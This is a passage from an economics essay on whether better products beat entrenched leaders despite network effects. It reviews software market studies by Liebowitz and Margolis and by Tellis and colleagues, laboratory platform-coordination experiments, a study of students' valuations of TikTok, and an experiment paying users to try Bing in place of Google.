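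These leaders all lost to products that offered something new rather than to copies. Phone messengers arrived along with a new device, and Google's search engine did a job that Yahoo's directory could no longer do. Gmail turned an inbox that people had to keep emptying into an archive. Chrome's speed mattered most as websites turned into programs, such as Gmail. Firefox came closest to being simply a better version of the leader, and it overtook Explorer in Europe but never led worldwide. Leaders in trouble did most of the copying. Microsoft gave Hotmail many of Gmail's features in 2011, a year before Gmail overtook it. Google+ was nearly a copy of Facebook, and it failed despite all of Google's distribution.

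## Statistical studies: do better-reviewed products take the lead?

Statistical studies can cover far more markets than case histories. They score each product's quality for each year and check whether the products that gain share score higher. Most of this work concerns personal computer software of the 1980s and 1990s, when magazines reviewed the main programs almost every year and the research firms IDC and Dataquest tracked sales.

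Liebowitz and Margolis, the economists who had disputed the QWERTY story, made the first systematic comparison of software products' quality with their shares of sales. In *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, a paper based on their 1999 book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*, they used magazine reviews to measure quality. They counted a "win" each time a reviewer named a product the best, and when a magazine gave scores, they rescaled them so that the top product always had 10.

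### Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel

Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program. It led the market for almost ten years. Microsoft brought Excel, until then a Macintosh program, to the PC in late 1987, and PC Magazine wrote that it made 1-2-3 "look like a rough draft".

But Excel ran under Windows, which few people used yet, and it was slow. *Major Markets*, the book's chapter on spreadsheets and word processors, describes a 1988 test in the magazine Personal Computing that gave Excel 1.3 for performance and its rivals about 7. The same reviewers ranked Excel first for practicality. So the date when Excel became the better product depends on how much speed counts. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, put it at 1989, using their own scoring of the reviews.

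The next year Microsoft released Windows 3.0, the first successful version, and Excel already ran on Windows. Lotus had spread its effort over several DOS versions, IBM's OS/2 system, and Improv, a clever program for the expensive NeXT computer, which failed. Excel gained about 8 points of market share a year and took the lead in 1993, four years after it passed 1-2-3 in Tellis and colleagues' quality scores.

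Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that users were right not to switch immediately. Rival programs often overtook each other, so it made sense to wait and see whether the next version of 1-2-3 would catch up, though two generations of it did not. Many offices also relied on macros, small programs that automate work in a spreadsheet, and having to convert them was a real obstacle to switching.

They also point out that Excel's share rose steadily, whereas in a tipping market the challenger's share should grow faster once it passes some threshold. This is weaker evidence against tipping than it seems, because people share spreadsheets mostly with colleagues. Each office could tip as a whole, at its own date, and Excel's national share would still rise smoothly.

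Borland's Quattro, a third program, never overtook 1-2-3, although most reviewers preferred it from 1988 to 1995 and it was much cheaper at first. It did narrow the gap in units sold from about 7:1 to 2:1. Liebowitz and Margolis explain that anyone leaving 1-2-3 had good reason to go straight to Excel, the best of the three. That is plausible, but it means a product can be better than the leader for seven years and still trail it.

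Owning Windows presumably helped Microsoft, but Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Excel and Word were also far ahead on the Macintosh, where Apple owned the operating system. Between 1988 and 1990, Microsoft's share there was 40 to 60 percentage points higher than on the PC. This is good evidence that Microsoft could win without controlling the operating system, though its competition was weak, since Lotus had no Macintosh spreadsheet at the time.

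### Word, Quicken and Internet Explorer

The leading word processor changed twice. According to Tellis and colleagues, WordPerfect passed WordStar on quality in 1985 and in sales in 1989. An IEEE Computer Society timeline puts the change in leader around the release of WordPerfect 4.2 in 1986, which would make the delay between leading on quality and leading in sales much shorter. Microsoft Word then passed WordPerfect on quality in 1991 and in sales in 1993. Word for Windows won 16 product reviews in seven years and WordPerfect won 2, according to a press review on the website of the book's publisher, the Independent Institute.

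Linux Today's *It’s a Word World, Isn’t It?* quotes a New York Times article that attributes WordPerfect's fall to blunders by its owner, Novell, and to Microsoft's office suite. Novell bought WordPerfect only in 1994, after Word had taken the lead, so its blunders can't have started the decline. The suite is harder to rule out as a cause, because people who bought it for Excel also got Word.

Microsoft lost the personal finance market. Managing Your Money led it in the 1980s, with a list price of $220. Intuit's Quicken did less but cost $60. The two sold in nearly equal numbers in 1989, and a year later Quicken was outselling Managing Your Money 15 to 1. Microsoft launched Money in 1991, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that heavy promotion and loss-leader pricing had "barely made a dent" in Quicken's position. Microsoft then agreed to buy Intuit, but federal antitrust authorities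 derailed the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Microsoft to Give Quicken a Run for Its Money Program*.

The two studies disagree about why Quicken won. Tellis and colleagues rate it ahead on quality from 1988, two years before it led in sales. Liebowitz and Margolis think it had only caught up on quality by then, and they credit its price. Both teams worked from computer magazines, so the disagreement shows how much the results depend on how reviewers' words are turned into numbers.

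Money later caught up with Quicken. The Los Angeles Times' *Bottom Line* called the 1998 versions of both programs excellent, yet Quicken had 80 percent of the market in early 2000, according to Directions on Microsoft (2000). eWeek's *Finance Packages* made Money 2005 its Editors' Choice but advised committed Quicken users that upgrading would serve them perfectly well. InternetNews' *Microsoft Revamps its Money Offerings* (2004) still described Money as "market-lagging" and mentioned new features to help Quicken customers switch. Quality or price can explain how Quicken took the lead, but switching costs seem to better explain why it stayed ahead once the products were about equal, since its users had years of financial records in it.

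Browsers show a limit of the method. Netscape won most reviews until mid-1996, and Internet Explorer won them afterwards. Explorer's share hardly grew while it was free but worse, then rose about 40 points in the two years from July 1996. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that quality could explain all of this, but admit they can't be sure the quality gap was large enough. Microsoft was also obstructing Netscape's distribution in those years, as a court later found, and comparing reviews with market share can't separate the two causes.

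### Microsoft's money and Microsoft's reviews

Critics of the book noted that its publisher, the Independent Institute, had taken money from Microsoft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Microsoft Ads Were Funded by Software Giant* (1999) reported that Microsoft had paid most of the cost of newspaper advertisements in which the institute backed the company in its antitrust trial. The institute replied that Microsoft supplied about 8 percent of its funds and that it had organised the book entirely by itself. A Wall Street Journal review, which the institute reprinted, reported that Microsoft had also hired the two economists as consultants.

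These are good reasons to check the finding. Tellis and colleagues scored the reviews independently and found the same order of events for Excel and Word.

Harvard Business School researchers also counted reviews. MacCormack, Iansiti and Silverthorne, in *The Secret of How Microsoft Stays on Top*, credit the company's success to its skill at spotting technological trends. Microsoft's *newsflash*, a post on a company blog, reports from the 2002 study that Microsoft's products won more than two-thirds of the comparative reviews, and won half or fewer in only one year out of fifteen. These wins are evidence that the products were good, but a count of them can't show whether Microsoft's share rose where it won and stalled where it lost.

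### Nineteen markets at once

Tellis and colleagues collected data on 19 markets, mostly for software, and two or three brands in each. They used reviews from PC Magazine, PC/Computing, PC World and Macworld. Since many reviews had no scores, two trained readers rated their wording on a scale from 2 to 10. In the appendix's examples, "Editor's Choice" earns 10, "a good choice" earns 8, and "Definitely avoid" earns 2. The readers agreed 87 percent of the time, and the researchers averaged their scores. A product with no review in a given year kept its score from the previous year.

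They measured a product's network by adding up its market share over the last three years, reasoning that people replace software about that often and care which programs others use now. They then looked at every pair of brands in a market and found 34 cases in which the smaller one overtook the larger. In 22 of those cases, a new product took first place overall.

In 6 of the 34 cases, the smaller brand took the quality lead in the same year it pulled ahead. In 17 it had done so in an earlier year, and in 7 it had been better all along. The other 4 had no link to quality, so 30 of the 34, or 88 percent, did. That is far above the roughly 50 percent expected if quality made no difference, since the brand that pulled ahead would then be the better one about half the time.

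Tellis and colleagues list 18 cases in which the quality lead changed hands and the sales lead didn't. In 8 of them the better brand was already the bigger one. In the other 10, a smaller brand became better but failed to overtake the leader, compared with 23 cases in which it succeeded. Six of the 10 were small brands or had only a brief advantage, and for the other 4 the data may have ended too soon. But neither count includes smaller brands that were better throughout and never overtook the leader, because no lead changed hands, and these are the brands that the theory of lock-in is about.

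| Market | Successive leaders | Years from quality lead to sales lead |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | Mosaic, Netscape, Internet Explorer | 1 |
| Internet service providers | Prodigy, CompuServe, AOL | 1 |
| Presentation software | Freelance, Harvard Graphics, PowerPoint | 1 |
| Personal finance | Managing Your Money, Quicken | 2 |
| PC operating systems | DOS, Windows | 2 |
| PC word processors | WordStar, WordPerfect, Word | 4 for WordPerfect, 2 for Word |
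| PC spreadsheets | Lotus 1-2-3, Excel | 4 |
| Mac desktop publishing | PageMaker, QuarkXPress | 4 |
| Network operating systems | NetWare, Windows NT | 5 |

The delays tend to be longer where people exchange files or share a system. Tellis and colleagues take this to mean that network effects slow a better product's rise but don't prevent it.

They report that a market leader lasted 3.8 years on average, but that figure is too low. For most markets they divided the years observed by the number of leaders, which treats a lead as finished even if it was still going when the data ended, as Excel's and Word's were. The average also leaves out two markets whose leader never changed, PC microprocessors over 18 years and Macintosh spreadsheets over 10. Including them would raise it to about 4.9 years.

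### Which came first

Reviewers might praise whatever sells. To check, Tellis and colleagues used a Granger test, which measures whether last year's value of one variable helps to predict this year's value of a second, once the second variable's own past is taken into account. They found that quality scores helped to predict the next year's market share, but not the other way around.

By their estimates, one extra point of quality adds 1.4 points of market share the next year, and about three-quarters of any share carries over from each year to the next. A score that stayed one point higher would therefore add about 6 points of share in the long run, and a two-point rise, from "good" to "excellent", would add about 12. That is a real gain but far smaller than the share 1-2-3 lost, so the average effect across all these markets is much milder than in the famous cases.

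The estimated chance that a smaller brand would overtake a larger one after becoming the better product peaked around the third year. Each extra point in the quality gap raised the odds by 37 percent. The relative size of the two networks made no statistically reliable difference.

In *Quality May Not Win*, a comment in the same journal issue as Ratchford (2009), Peter Rossi objected that a weather forecast also comes before the weather and helps to predict it without causing it. Good reviews could likewise come from critics who are quick to recognise a coming winner. Tellis and colleagues replied that they ran the test mainly to rule out reviewers following sales, which it does fairly well. It is less suited to ruling out reviewers who anticipate sales, and the scoring scale makes this a real concern. One of the phrases that earns a 10 is that a product "has a very good chance of establishing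 a new standard", which is a forecast of market share.

Rossi also disputed the claim that quality matters more than network size. In the regression he trusted most, the coefficient on network size was nearly twice the one on quality. Because the two are in different units, Tellis and colleagues recalculated the effect of a typical change in each, and got 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for network size. Quality therefore accounted for more of the yearly change in market share, though the two together explained only 17 percent of it. The comparison does not show how much better a newcomer must be to overcome a given network, which is the question that matters for lock-in.

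In another comment, Jennifer Brown and John Morgan raised a slower form of reverse causation. The company behind a winning product can pay for improvements, as Microsoft did with its early browser, so the product may become the best years after it becomes the biggest. A test that goes back only one year would miss this.

### How followers can help the better product

According to Tellis and colleagues, network effects may even have helped better products win. Some buyers study the products and choose the best. Others copy their coworkers, some of whom have studied the products, so the better product spreads from informed buyers to the rest. In the study's regressions, network size strengthened the effect of quality across the 19 markets.

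They conclude that the whole market will move to the better product in this way, but this requires enough informed buyers. Suppose everyone starts on the old product, and in each round of purchases some buyers go by quality while each of the others asks three colleagues at random and buys whatever at least two of them use. If 20 percent of buyers go by quality, the better product passes half the market in the fifth round and eventually takes all of it. If only 10 percent do, it stalls at about 17 percent, and the threshold between the two outcomes is one buyer in nine. Nobody measured the share of informed buyers in the 19 markets, but it was probably well above that threshold among computer users of the 1980s, who read magazines to choose a spreadsheet.

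### What reviews and sales figures miss

Ratchford found the results impressive but pointed out that they cover only products that firms launched. If a firm gave up on a better program because it expected to lose to the leader's network, the program is missing from the data, and quality appears to matter more than it does. Tellis and colleagues answered that some brands entered with worse products than their rivals and improved later. So firms did sometimes enter despite poor prospects, but this doesn't show how many good products never appeared.

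Ratchford's point about compatibility matters more for network monopolies. Excel could read Lotus files, and Word had functions compatible with WordPerfect's. In the earlier messaging example, full interoperability let a better product win whatever people expected others to do. The spreadsheet and word processor markets were closer to that case than to a closed messenger, so they are a poor test of whether quality can beat a strong network effect.

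Bundling also helped some winners, because new computers came with Microsoft's programs preinstalled. Tellis and colleagues don't think this was the main reason they won, and cite the failure of Microsoft Money. Liebowitz and Margolis report that preinstalled copies made up only about 10 percent of Microsoft's office suite sales in 1996 and 1997.

Operating systems probably have the strongest network effects of all these products. Ratchford notes that DOS and then Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the Macintosh or Linux. Tellis and colleagues record the move from DOS to Windows as a quick victory for quality, but Microsoft was replacing its own product with one that ran the old programs. They also treat PCs and Macs as separate markets, so their data don't cover competition between Windows and the Macintosh. In MIT Technology Review's *Benevolent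 Microsoft?* (2000), a critic of Liebowitz and Margolis's book wrote that he would have preferred an iMac, but everyone in his office used a PC.

The analysis also omits advertising and distribution. A third commentator, David Reibstein, argued that firms advertise their better products more, so part of the apparent effect of quality may be due to advertising. Tellis and colleagues accept this but say that the omission also inflates the estimate for network size. It could still inflate one estimate more than the other. A reader of *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products*, their summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, alleged without offering evidence that Microsoft punished magazines for bad reviews.

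All of these data end in the 1990s. Gretz and Basuroy (2013) studied video games from 1995 to 2007 and found that the effects of quality and network size vary over a product generation. If that holds for software, an average over all years hides periods when one matters much more than the other.

The 19 markets also resemble the phone market more than today's free services. Most of the programs were paid products that came out in numbered versions, so customers had to choose again every few years. Google has already led web search for longer than Tellis and colleagues observed any software market.

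## Laboratory and survey experiments on getting stuck with a worse product

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the quality gap between two products instead of estimating it from magazine reviews, gives the worse product a head start, and watches whether people leave it. Researchers have also run experiments outside the laboratory, on sign-ups for a new service and on how much payment students would accept to give up TikTok.

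### A head start for the worse platform

In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published what they believed was the first laboratory test of the QWERTY story. They put people in groups of four, with two players of each type. The types were like buyers and sellers, and the two platforms they chose between were like marketplace apps. A seller wants both buyers on the same app and would rather not share them with the other seller. For the first five rounds only one app was open, usually the worse one. The other then opened, and for ten more rounds each player chose an app without talking to the rest. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 people took part and played 60 runs in all.

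Heggedal and Helland (2014) reprint the payoffs in *Platform Selection in the Lab*. The table gives the points a player earned per round in one version of the game, after subtracting each app's fee (2 points for the better app and 5 for the worse one).

| Who else is on the player's app | Better app | Worse app |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other type, and the player's competitor | 4 | 2 |
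| One of the other type, without the competitor | 7 | 5 |
| Everyone | 9 | 7 |
| Both of the other type, without the competitor | 10 | 8 |

Quality here means how many points each player earns when everyone is on the app, which is 9 for the better app and 7 for the worse one. A player who switches to the better app while everyone else stays drops from 7 points to 1. In terms of the earlier messaging example, the quality gap is 2, the network effect is 8 and the switching cost is zero. In theory, the group could therefore either stay or move.

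In all 60 runs of Hossain and Morgan's experiment, the players settled on one app, and it was never the worse one. When the better app was more expensive, it took four rounds to reach 90 percent of players. When the better app had opened first, a few people tried the new one, but the novelty wore off after two rounds. They concluded that the danger of lock-in existed mainly "in the minds of theorists". *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agreed that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

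But players in this game risk little by trying the better app. Someone who tries it alone loses 6 points in that round and can go back in the next. If the others follow, everyone gains 2 points in each remaining round, so the first player recovers the loss after three of them. A buyer and a seller who switch together lose nothing, because each still earns 7 points.

Bozzo (2009), writing on the blog Angry Bear, objected that the payoffs leave out products that improve with use or attract add-ons, and that other payoffs could easily produce lock-in. This is a good objection because, after five rounds on the worse app, players had no files to convert and no programs written for it, so its head start was little more than habit.

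### Platforms for different tastes

In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) used groups of four or eight players to test when two platforms can survive side by side. In half of the markets, both platforms could in theory last. Nearly all of them tipped to one platform anyway, even when the platforms were identical and nobody had a reason to change, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012). Where one platform was better, the players converged on it.

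The researchers then gave each type of player a favourite platform, but both platforms survived only when the difference in tastes clearly outweighed the difference in quality. Minor compared this with online dating, where the largest site at the time, Match.com, had less than 20 percent of the market and jdate.com did well by serving only Jewish singles. The advice to entrants was to look for markets whose customers want different things.

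This suggests that a rival to a network monopoly can keep a group of users without being better overall, as long as it suits that group much better. That is less encouraging for a new messaging app, since most people want roughly the same things from one.

### One payoff that should not matter

Heggedal and Helland repeated the original game with business students in Oslo and got nearly the same result. From the eighth round on, the better app kept more than 80 percent of the players, even when the worse one had opened first. They then changed one payoff and ran the game again. Each of the 108 students played only one version.

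Heggedal and Helland raised the payoff for a player who is on the worse app with both members of the other type and no competitor. It went from 13 points to 24 before the fee, so the 8 in the bottom row of the table became 19. This changes nothing for a player who reasons through the game, because someone in that position already preferred the worse app, where they earned 8 points, to the better one, where they would have earned 1.

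Suppose one seller has both buyers on the worse app while the other seller is alone on the better one. This position also cannot last, because three of the four players would gain by switching apps. The lone seller earns 1 point and would earn 7 by switching, which would cut the first seller's points from 19 to 7. Each buyer earns 2 points and would earn 7 by joining the lone seller.

Yet with the higher payoff, players moved away from the better app. Each student played three runs. Where the worse app had opened first, more than half of the players chose the better one as soon as they could, but in the free-choice rounds of the third run the better app's share was below 30 percent. Across all the sessions, 11 of the 15 groups in the third run never had all four members on the better app in the same round. With the original payoffs, ten of the 12 groups had all four members on it in at least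 eight of the ten rounds.

The most likely reason is that people repeat choices that have earned them more. If the other three players choose at random, the better app earns 5.38 points on average, while the worse one earns 3.88 with the original payoffs and 5.25 with the changed payoff. Someone going by experience would see a clear difference in the first game and almost none in the second. Heggedal and Helland found that players' own past earnings strongly predicted their choices in both games, but favoured the better app much more strongly in the original.

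Heggedal and Helland also tested whether groups fail because the worse platform is the safer bet for someone unsure what the others will do. Hossain and colleagues had used that setup in one version of their game, and the better platform's share stayed around 50 to 60 percent. Heggedal and Helland ran that version alongside the one in the table, where the better app was the safer bet, and groups failed about equally often in both. With only five groups in each session, though, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

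Contrary to the earlier finding, the head start also mattered. In the last run with the changed payoff, an average of 24 percent of players chose the better app when the worse one had opened first, and 51 percent chose it when it had opened first itself. With the original payoffs, the figures were 93 and 99 percent. Allowing for other influences, Heggedal and Helland estimate that starting with the worse app made a player 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one.

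Still, these groups were not locked in. With the changed payoff, 27 percent of players switched apps from one round to the next, compared with 4 percent in the original game. The groups failed to agree on an app, and they rarely settled on the worse one. The experiment refutes the idea that people always end up on the better platform, but it does not supply the missing example of a group that stays on a worse one.

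Heggedal and Helland interpret the 24 points as the high profit a seller earns when it has a platform's customers to itself. If the same holds in real marketplaces, a few conspicuous successes on a poor one could keep other sellers trying it.

### Who moves first

Players in these games could change their minds every round. In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, a move is final, and people don't know how much others like the new product. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016) tested that model in *Should I Stay or Should I Go? Bandwagons in the Lab*, with students who played 1,913 games in pairs.

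Each player drew a secret number between 0 and 10, which measured how much they liked the new platform. If both stayed on the old platform, each earned 7 points. If both moved, each earned their number plus 2. If only one moved, that player earned just their number, or half of it in a harsher version, and the player who stayed earned 5. Players could move in the first stage or wait to see what the other did.

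In the milder version, the model predicts that players with numbers above 6 will lead and those with numbers between 3 and 6 will wait and follow. Two players who each drew 5.5 would therefore both wait and get 7 points each, although moving together would have given them 7.5 each.

Followers behaved almost exactly as predicted. About 90 percent of those in the waiting range moved when the other player had moved, and more than 90 percent stayed when the other player had stayed. Players were less reliable at leading. In the milder version, players with numbers above 7 gained by moving whatever the other player did, and 92 percent of them led. In the harsher version, leading paid off only if the other player followed, and only 71 percent of players with equally high numbers led.

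Communication helped in one session, where 20 students could send each other a nonbinding message about which platform they would choose. Among pairs who preferred the same platform, earnings rose from 89 to 95 percent of the maximum. Heggedal and colleagues also calculated the effect of subsidies but did not test them on students. Each point spent on rewarding joint moves or compensating failed leaders would have added less than one point to the players' earnings.

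### What people hear about a new platform

Expectations play a large role in the theory, and *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations* (Boudreau, 2021) tested this during a real launch. An American university was opening an online platform where students and graduates could design internet-connected products together. Over 60 working days, it emailed invitations to 16,349 of them. Recipients were randomly assigned emails that forecast that 2,500, 10,000 or 25,000 users would join that year, gave the number who had already joined, or gave neither.

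About 5 percent of the people invited signed up. Including a forecast lowered that by about one percentage point on average, and the lowest forecast drew significantly fewer sign-ups than no forecast. Sign-ups were higher with larger forecasts, but not by enough to show that they worked better than no forecast. Mentioning the university's 20,000 students and 200,000 alumni in some emails made no difference, so people weren't just reacting to big numbers.

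Once there were more than 1,000 existing users to mention in the emails, the forecasts no longer had a measurable effect. This fits the theory, in which expectations matter most before a network exists. But Boudreau chose the 1,000 mark after looking at the data, which makes the pattern less convincing.

It is also unclear why a low forecast put people off. They may have expected to find too few partners, or taken it as a sign that the organisers doubted their own project. Boudreau discusses several mechanisms but can't separate them. The platform had no direct rival in the experiment, so the results are evidence that expectations can hold back a newcomer, but not that they can keep a worse product ahead of a better one.

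### Leaving alone and leaving together

It is hard to move a whole group of real users from one product to another in an experiment. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students priced leaving alone, leaving when other participants at their university were also asked to leave, and having all participants there leave together. To encourage honest answers about leaving alone, the researchers told students that they might later receive a randomly chosen offer, but only if their answers implied they would accept it.

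Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarise the answers for a policy audience.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| A user leaves while others are also asked to | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone leaves, as valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
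| Everyone leaves, as valued by users and non-users together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user in this sample, but the same users would pay $24 to be rid of it if everyone else left too. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it along with everyone else and $79 worse off being the only one to leave. This is why people use TikTok even though they would prefer that it weren't there.

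The ordinary network effect makes a product less valuable when others leave, but it can't explain why people would be glad to lose it. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this to the harm that users do to non-users, who miss jokes, news and invitations. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would pay something for everyone to leave it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using an app they wished didn't exist, named by 76 percent of such Instagram users and 40 percent of such TikTok users. As a check, the researchers asked about map apps, which have no social side, and only 5 percent of students wanted a world without them.

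The numbers for a joint exit are less reliable than those for leaving alone. The study's registration, Bursztyn (2025), describes a lottery that made some students actually leave by themselves, but lists none for a whole campus. Students who thought a joint exit would never happen may have answered more freely. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted just a month off alongside others. The participants were students, who probably worry more about missing out than older users do. Some of the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, that organises group breaks from social media.

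Even taken at face value, this is not lock-in in the strict sense. Four in ten TikTok users did not want everyone to leave, so a joint exit would have made them worse off. The experiment also compared TikTok with no TikTok, whereas lock-in theory concerns users who stay with a product despite a better rival. Bursztyn and colleagues add that splitting the market among more platforms would not obviously help, since people could fear missing out on each one.

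The result still weakens one common argument for the quality explanation, Schmidt's claim that people would leave Google if it stopped being useful. That claim assumes that continued use is a sign of satisfaction, which need not be true of social media. A platform can gain users by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues give the examples of TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which hides full threads from them.

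### From four players to a whole market

The four-player game is a fair model of a family choosing a messaging app. Family members know one another and can go back if the new app disappoints them. They should find switching easier than the players in Hossain and Morgan's experiment did, because those players could not talk to each other. Switching becomes harder when each member also belongs to a school class, a sports club and an office that the family cannot move to the new app. Groups of eight also settled on the better platform, but nobody has run such a game with thousands of players whose social circles overlap.

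Players could also see in a table that the better app would earn them 9 points and the worse one 7, whereas real users have to try a product to learn how good it is. When only the other player's tastes were hidden, more than a quarter of those who should have led held back. Uncertainty about the product itself would presumably make people even more cautious. The marketplace game also gives players a reason to avoid their own type, which fits eBay or a dating site much better than WhatsApp, where every extra contact is welcome.

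Unlike the players, real users can also multi-home, or use competing services at once. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) concludes that multi-homing turned the move from Twitter to Bluesky, a similar service, from a coordination problem into a series of separate decisions. It also concludes that the contacts who drew people to Bluesky kept them there. But the migration happened during unusually bitter arguments over how Twitter was run, which gave many people a reason to leave at the same time, and a rival that is only a little better doesn't have that advantage.

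Students on one campus can talk to each other freely, and many would pay for a joint break from TikTok, yet they keep using it. The collective-trap study is therefore a better guide to large social networks than the 60 successful runs in Hong Kong, although its estimates are less reliable. For small groups with known alternatives, the laboratory evidence is stronger, and it suggests that the better product tends to win. Neither kind of experiment is very informative about search engines, because people can leave Google without consulting anyone. Researchers can learn a good deal about search by offering a rival to one user at a time.

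## What happens when people try another search engine, or get a new default

In the spring of 2024, Allcott and colleagues paid some Americans who searched on desktop and laptop computers to try a rival search engine, and recorded who kept using it. Companies and regulators have also changed the default search engine for millions of people at once, so we can compare the experiment's results with the effects of those changes.

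### Four ways of putting the choice to Google users

Allcott and colleagues used Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, to recruit adults who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used over the next two months and recovered their searches from the two weeks before. The analysis covers the 1,461 who searched often enough, had consistent records and stayed to the end. About 96 percent used Google.

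The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A control group got instructions for changing bookmarks. People in the forced-choice group had to open the settings page and pick a default, knowing they could keep the one they had. People in the changed-default group could earn $10 by making Bing their default and using it for two days, and got no further instructions. People in the paid-trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a default again, without payment.

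| Group | Bing's share of searches during the offer (percent) | Bing's share near the end of the two months (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No offer | About 1 |
| Forced choice | No offer | 2.5 |
| Paid trial, two weeks | 60 | 22 |
| Changed default, two days | 73 | 40 |

These shares count everyone in a group, including people who turned the money down.

### Most people pick Google, but many keep Bing after using it

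In the forced-choice group, only 1.2 percent of Google users moved to Bing. The researchers had led them to the right setting, so more would have moved if the trouble of finding it had been holding many people back. Allcott and colleagues estimated the cost of changing the setting at less than half a cent per two weeks. Of the 32 Bing users in the group, 14 percent picked Google. That sample is small, but the result suggests that a choice screen on every computer could slightly raise Google's share.

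In the paid trial, by contrast, $1 moved 31 percent of searches to Bing for two weeks, so many people care little which search engine they use. But $25 moved only 74 percent, so others care a lot. At $10, 58 percent of Google users switched, and 33 percent of them kept Bing when they had to choose again after the two weeks.

People who accept $10 to try Bing are probably less attached to Google than those who refuse, so the 33 percent can't be applied to everyone. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. In the last week, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the paid-trial group and 2.5 percent in the forced-choice group. Both groups had chosen their default without payment, and the only difference was that the paid-trial group had first been offered money to try Bing.

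The main change was in users' opinion of Bing. In an exit survey of people who had kept it, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give several reasons). Only 5 percent said they had always meant to switch. On a scale from −2 for "Google is a lot better" to 2 for "Bing is a lot better", the average Google user started at −1.43 and moved up by 0.53 after the trial, which narrowed Google's lead by more than a third.

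Bing users who were paid to try Google did not learn much from doing so. Afterwards, they made 16 percent of their searches on Google, about the same share as Bing users who had only been required to choose a search engine. The paid users presumably knew Google already, as nearly everyone does.

In the changed-default group, 81 percent took the $10. Among those who did, Bing's share fell from 100 percent to 66 after a week, 60 after two weeks and 46 after two months. This slow decline is hard to explain by preference alone, because someone who preferred Google could have gone back on the third day. Of those still on Bing at the end, 38 percent said they wanted to keep it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

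The table gives a rough check on these answers. Bing kept 40 percent of searches when nobody asked people to choose again, and 22 percent when the researchers did. The 18-point difference is about 45 percent of Bing's original share, close to the 42 percent of people who admitted to neglect. The check is rough because more people accepted $10 for two days than for two weeks, and two days gives people less time to learn to like Bing.

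### How much the search results themselves matter

The researchers also secretly made Bing worse for some of the people in the $10 trial. They used the extension to reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page, so the best link came last. The share of searches in which people clicked the top link fell from about 24 percent to about 9 percent.

People noticed the difference. Those with ordinary Bing raised their rating of its links by 0.26 points, while those with the reversed results lowered theirs by 0.14 points. Google users had expected Bing to be almost as bad as Bing with its results in reverse order, which is strong evidence that they were mistaken about its quality.

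Yet the worse results hardly affected which search engine people kept. Reversing them lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Even people who saw the reversed results rated Bing slightly higher overall than before they tried it. Some of what Allcott and colleagues call learning may therefore be familiarity, or a wish to please the people paying them. Their main results barely change if they treat the effect as habit, because people come to value Bing more either way.

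For some other participants, the extension removed most of Bing's advertisements. This didn't lead more people to use Bing either, perhaps because search advertisements are easy to skip and some are useful. An extension fault may have affected a few people in this group, but excluding them doesn't change the conclusion.

In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to their data, "quality" covers the relevance of results, the advertisements, and everything else that all users like or dislike about a search engine, including Microsoft's reward points. Most people prefer Google by this broad measure, but we can't tell from the experiment which feature they prefer it for. The order of the links seems to account for a small part of their preference.

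### The limits of the sample

The participants were younger, better educated and richer than American adults in general. They also take surveys for money, so they may be unusually willing to change a habit for $10. The study left out people who used several browsers or often shared their computer, and probably missed most computers that employers manage. Bing was the only alternative offered, and two months is a short time to judge whether someone will ever switch back.

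Several of the researchers have ties to Google or Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff once worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. The team wrote in ProMarket that Microsoft had no right to review the paper, and it registered its analysis plan before collecting the data. The findings are awkward for both companies, since most people prefer Google, but partly because they underrate Bing.

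The biggest gap is phones, where parts of the experiment were impossible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) from the Google search case, reprinted in part in HackerNoon's *Google's Monopoly*, argues that defaults are much stronger there. It cites Microsoft's estimate that becoming the default would bring the company 54 percent of searches on iPhones but only 16 percent on Macs. Microsoft also told Apple in 2018 that being the default in Safari would raise Microsoft's share of iPhone searches from about 2 to 57 percent. Microsoft had reason to be optimistic because it wanted that deal, but Google also assumed in its own forecasts that it would lose more than twice as much revenue on phones as on desktops.

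Google based its phone forecast on what happened in 2012, when Apple replaced Google Maps with its own maps on the iPhone. Google Maps lost 60 percent of its peak use there, even though Apple publicly apologised for how poorly its maps worked. The comparison is imperfect because Google had no replacement app on the iPhone until that December, so people who missed Google Maps couldn't get it back by changing a setting.

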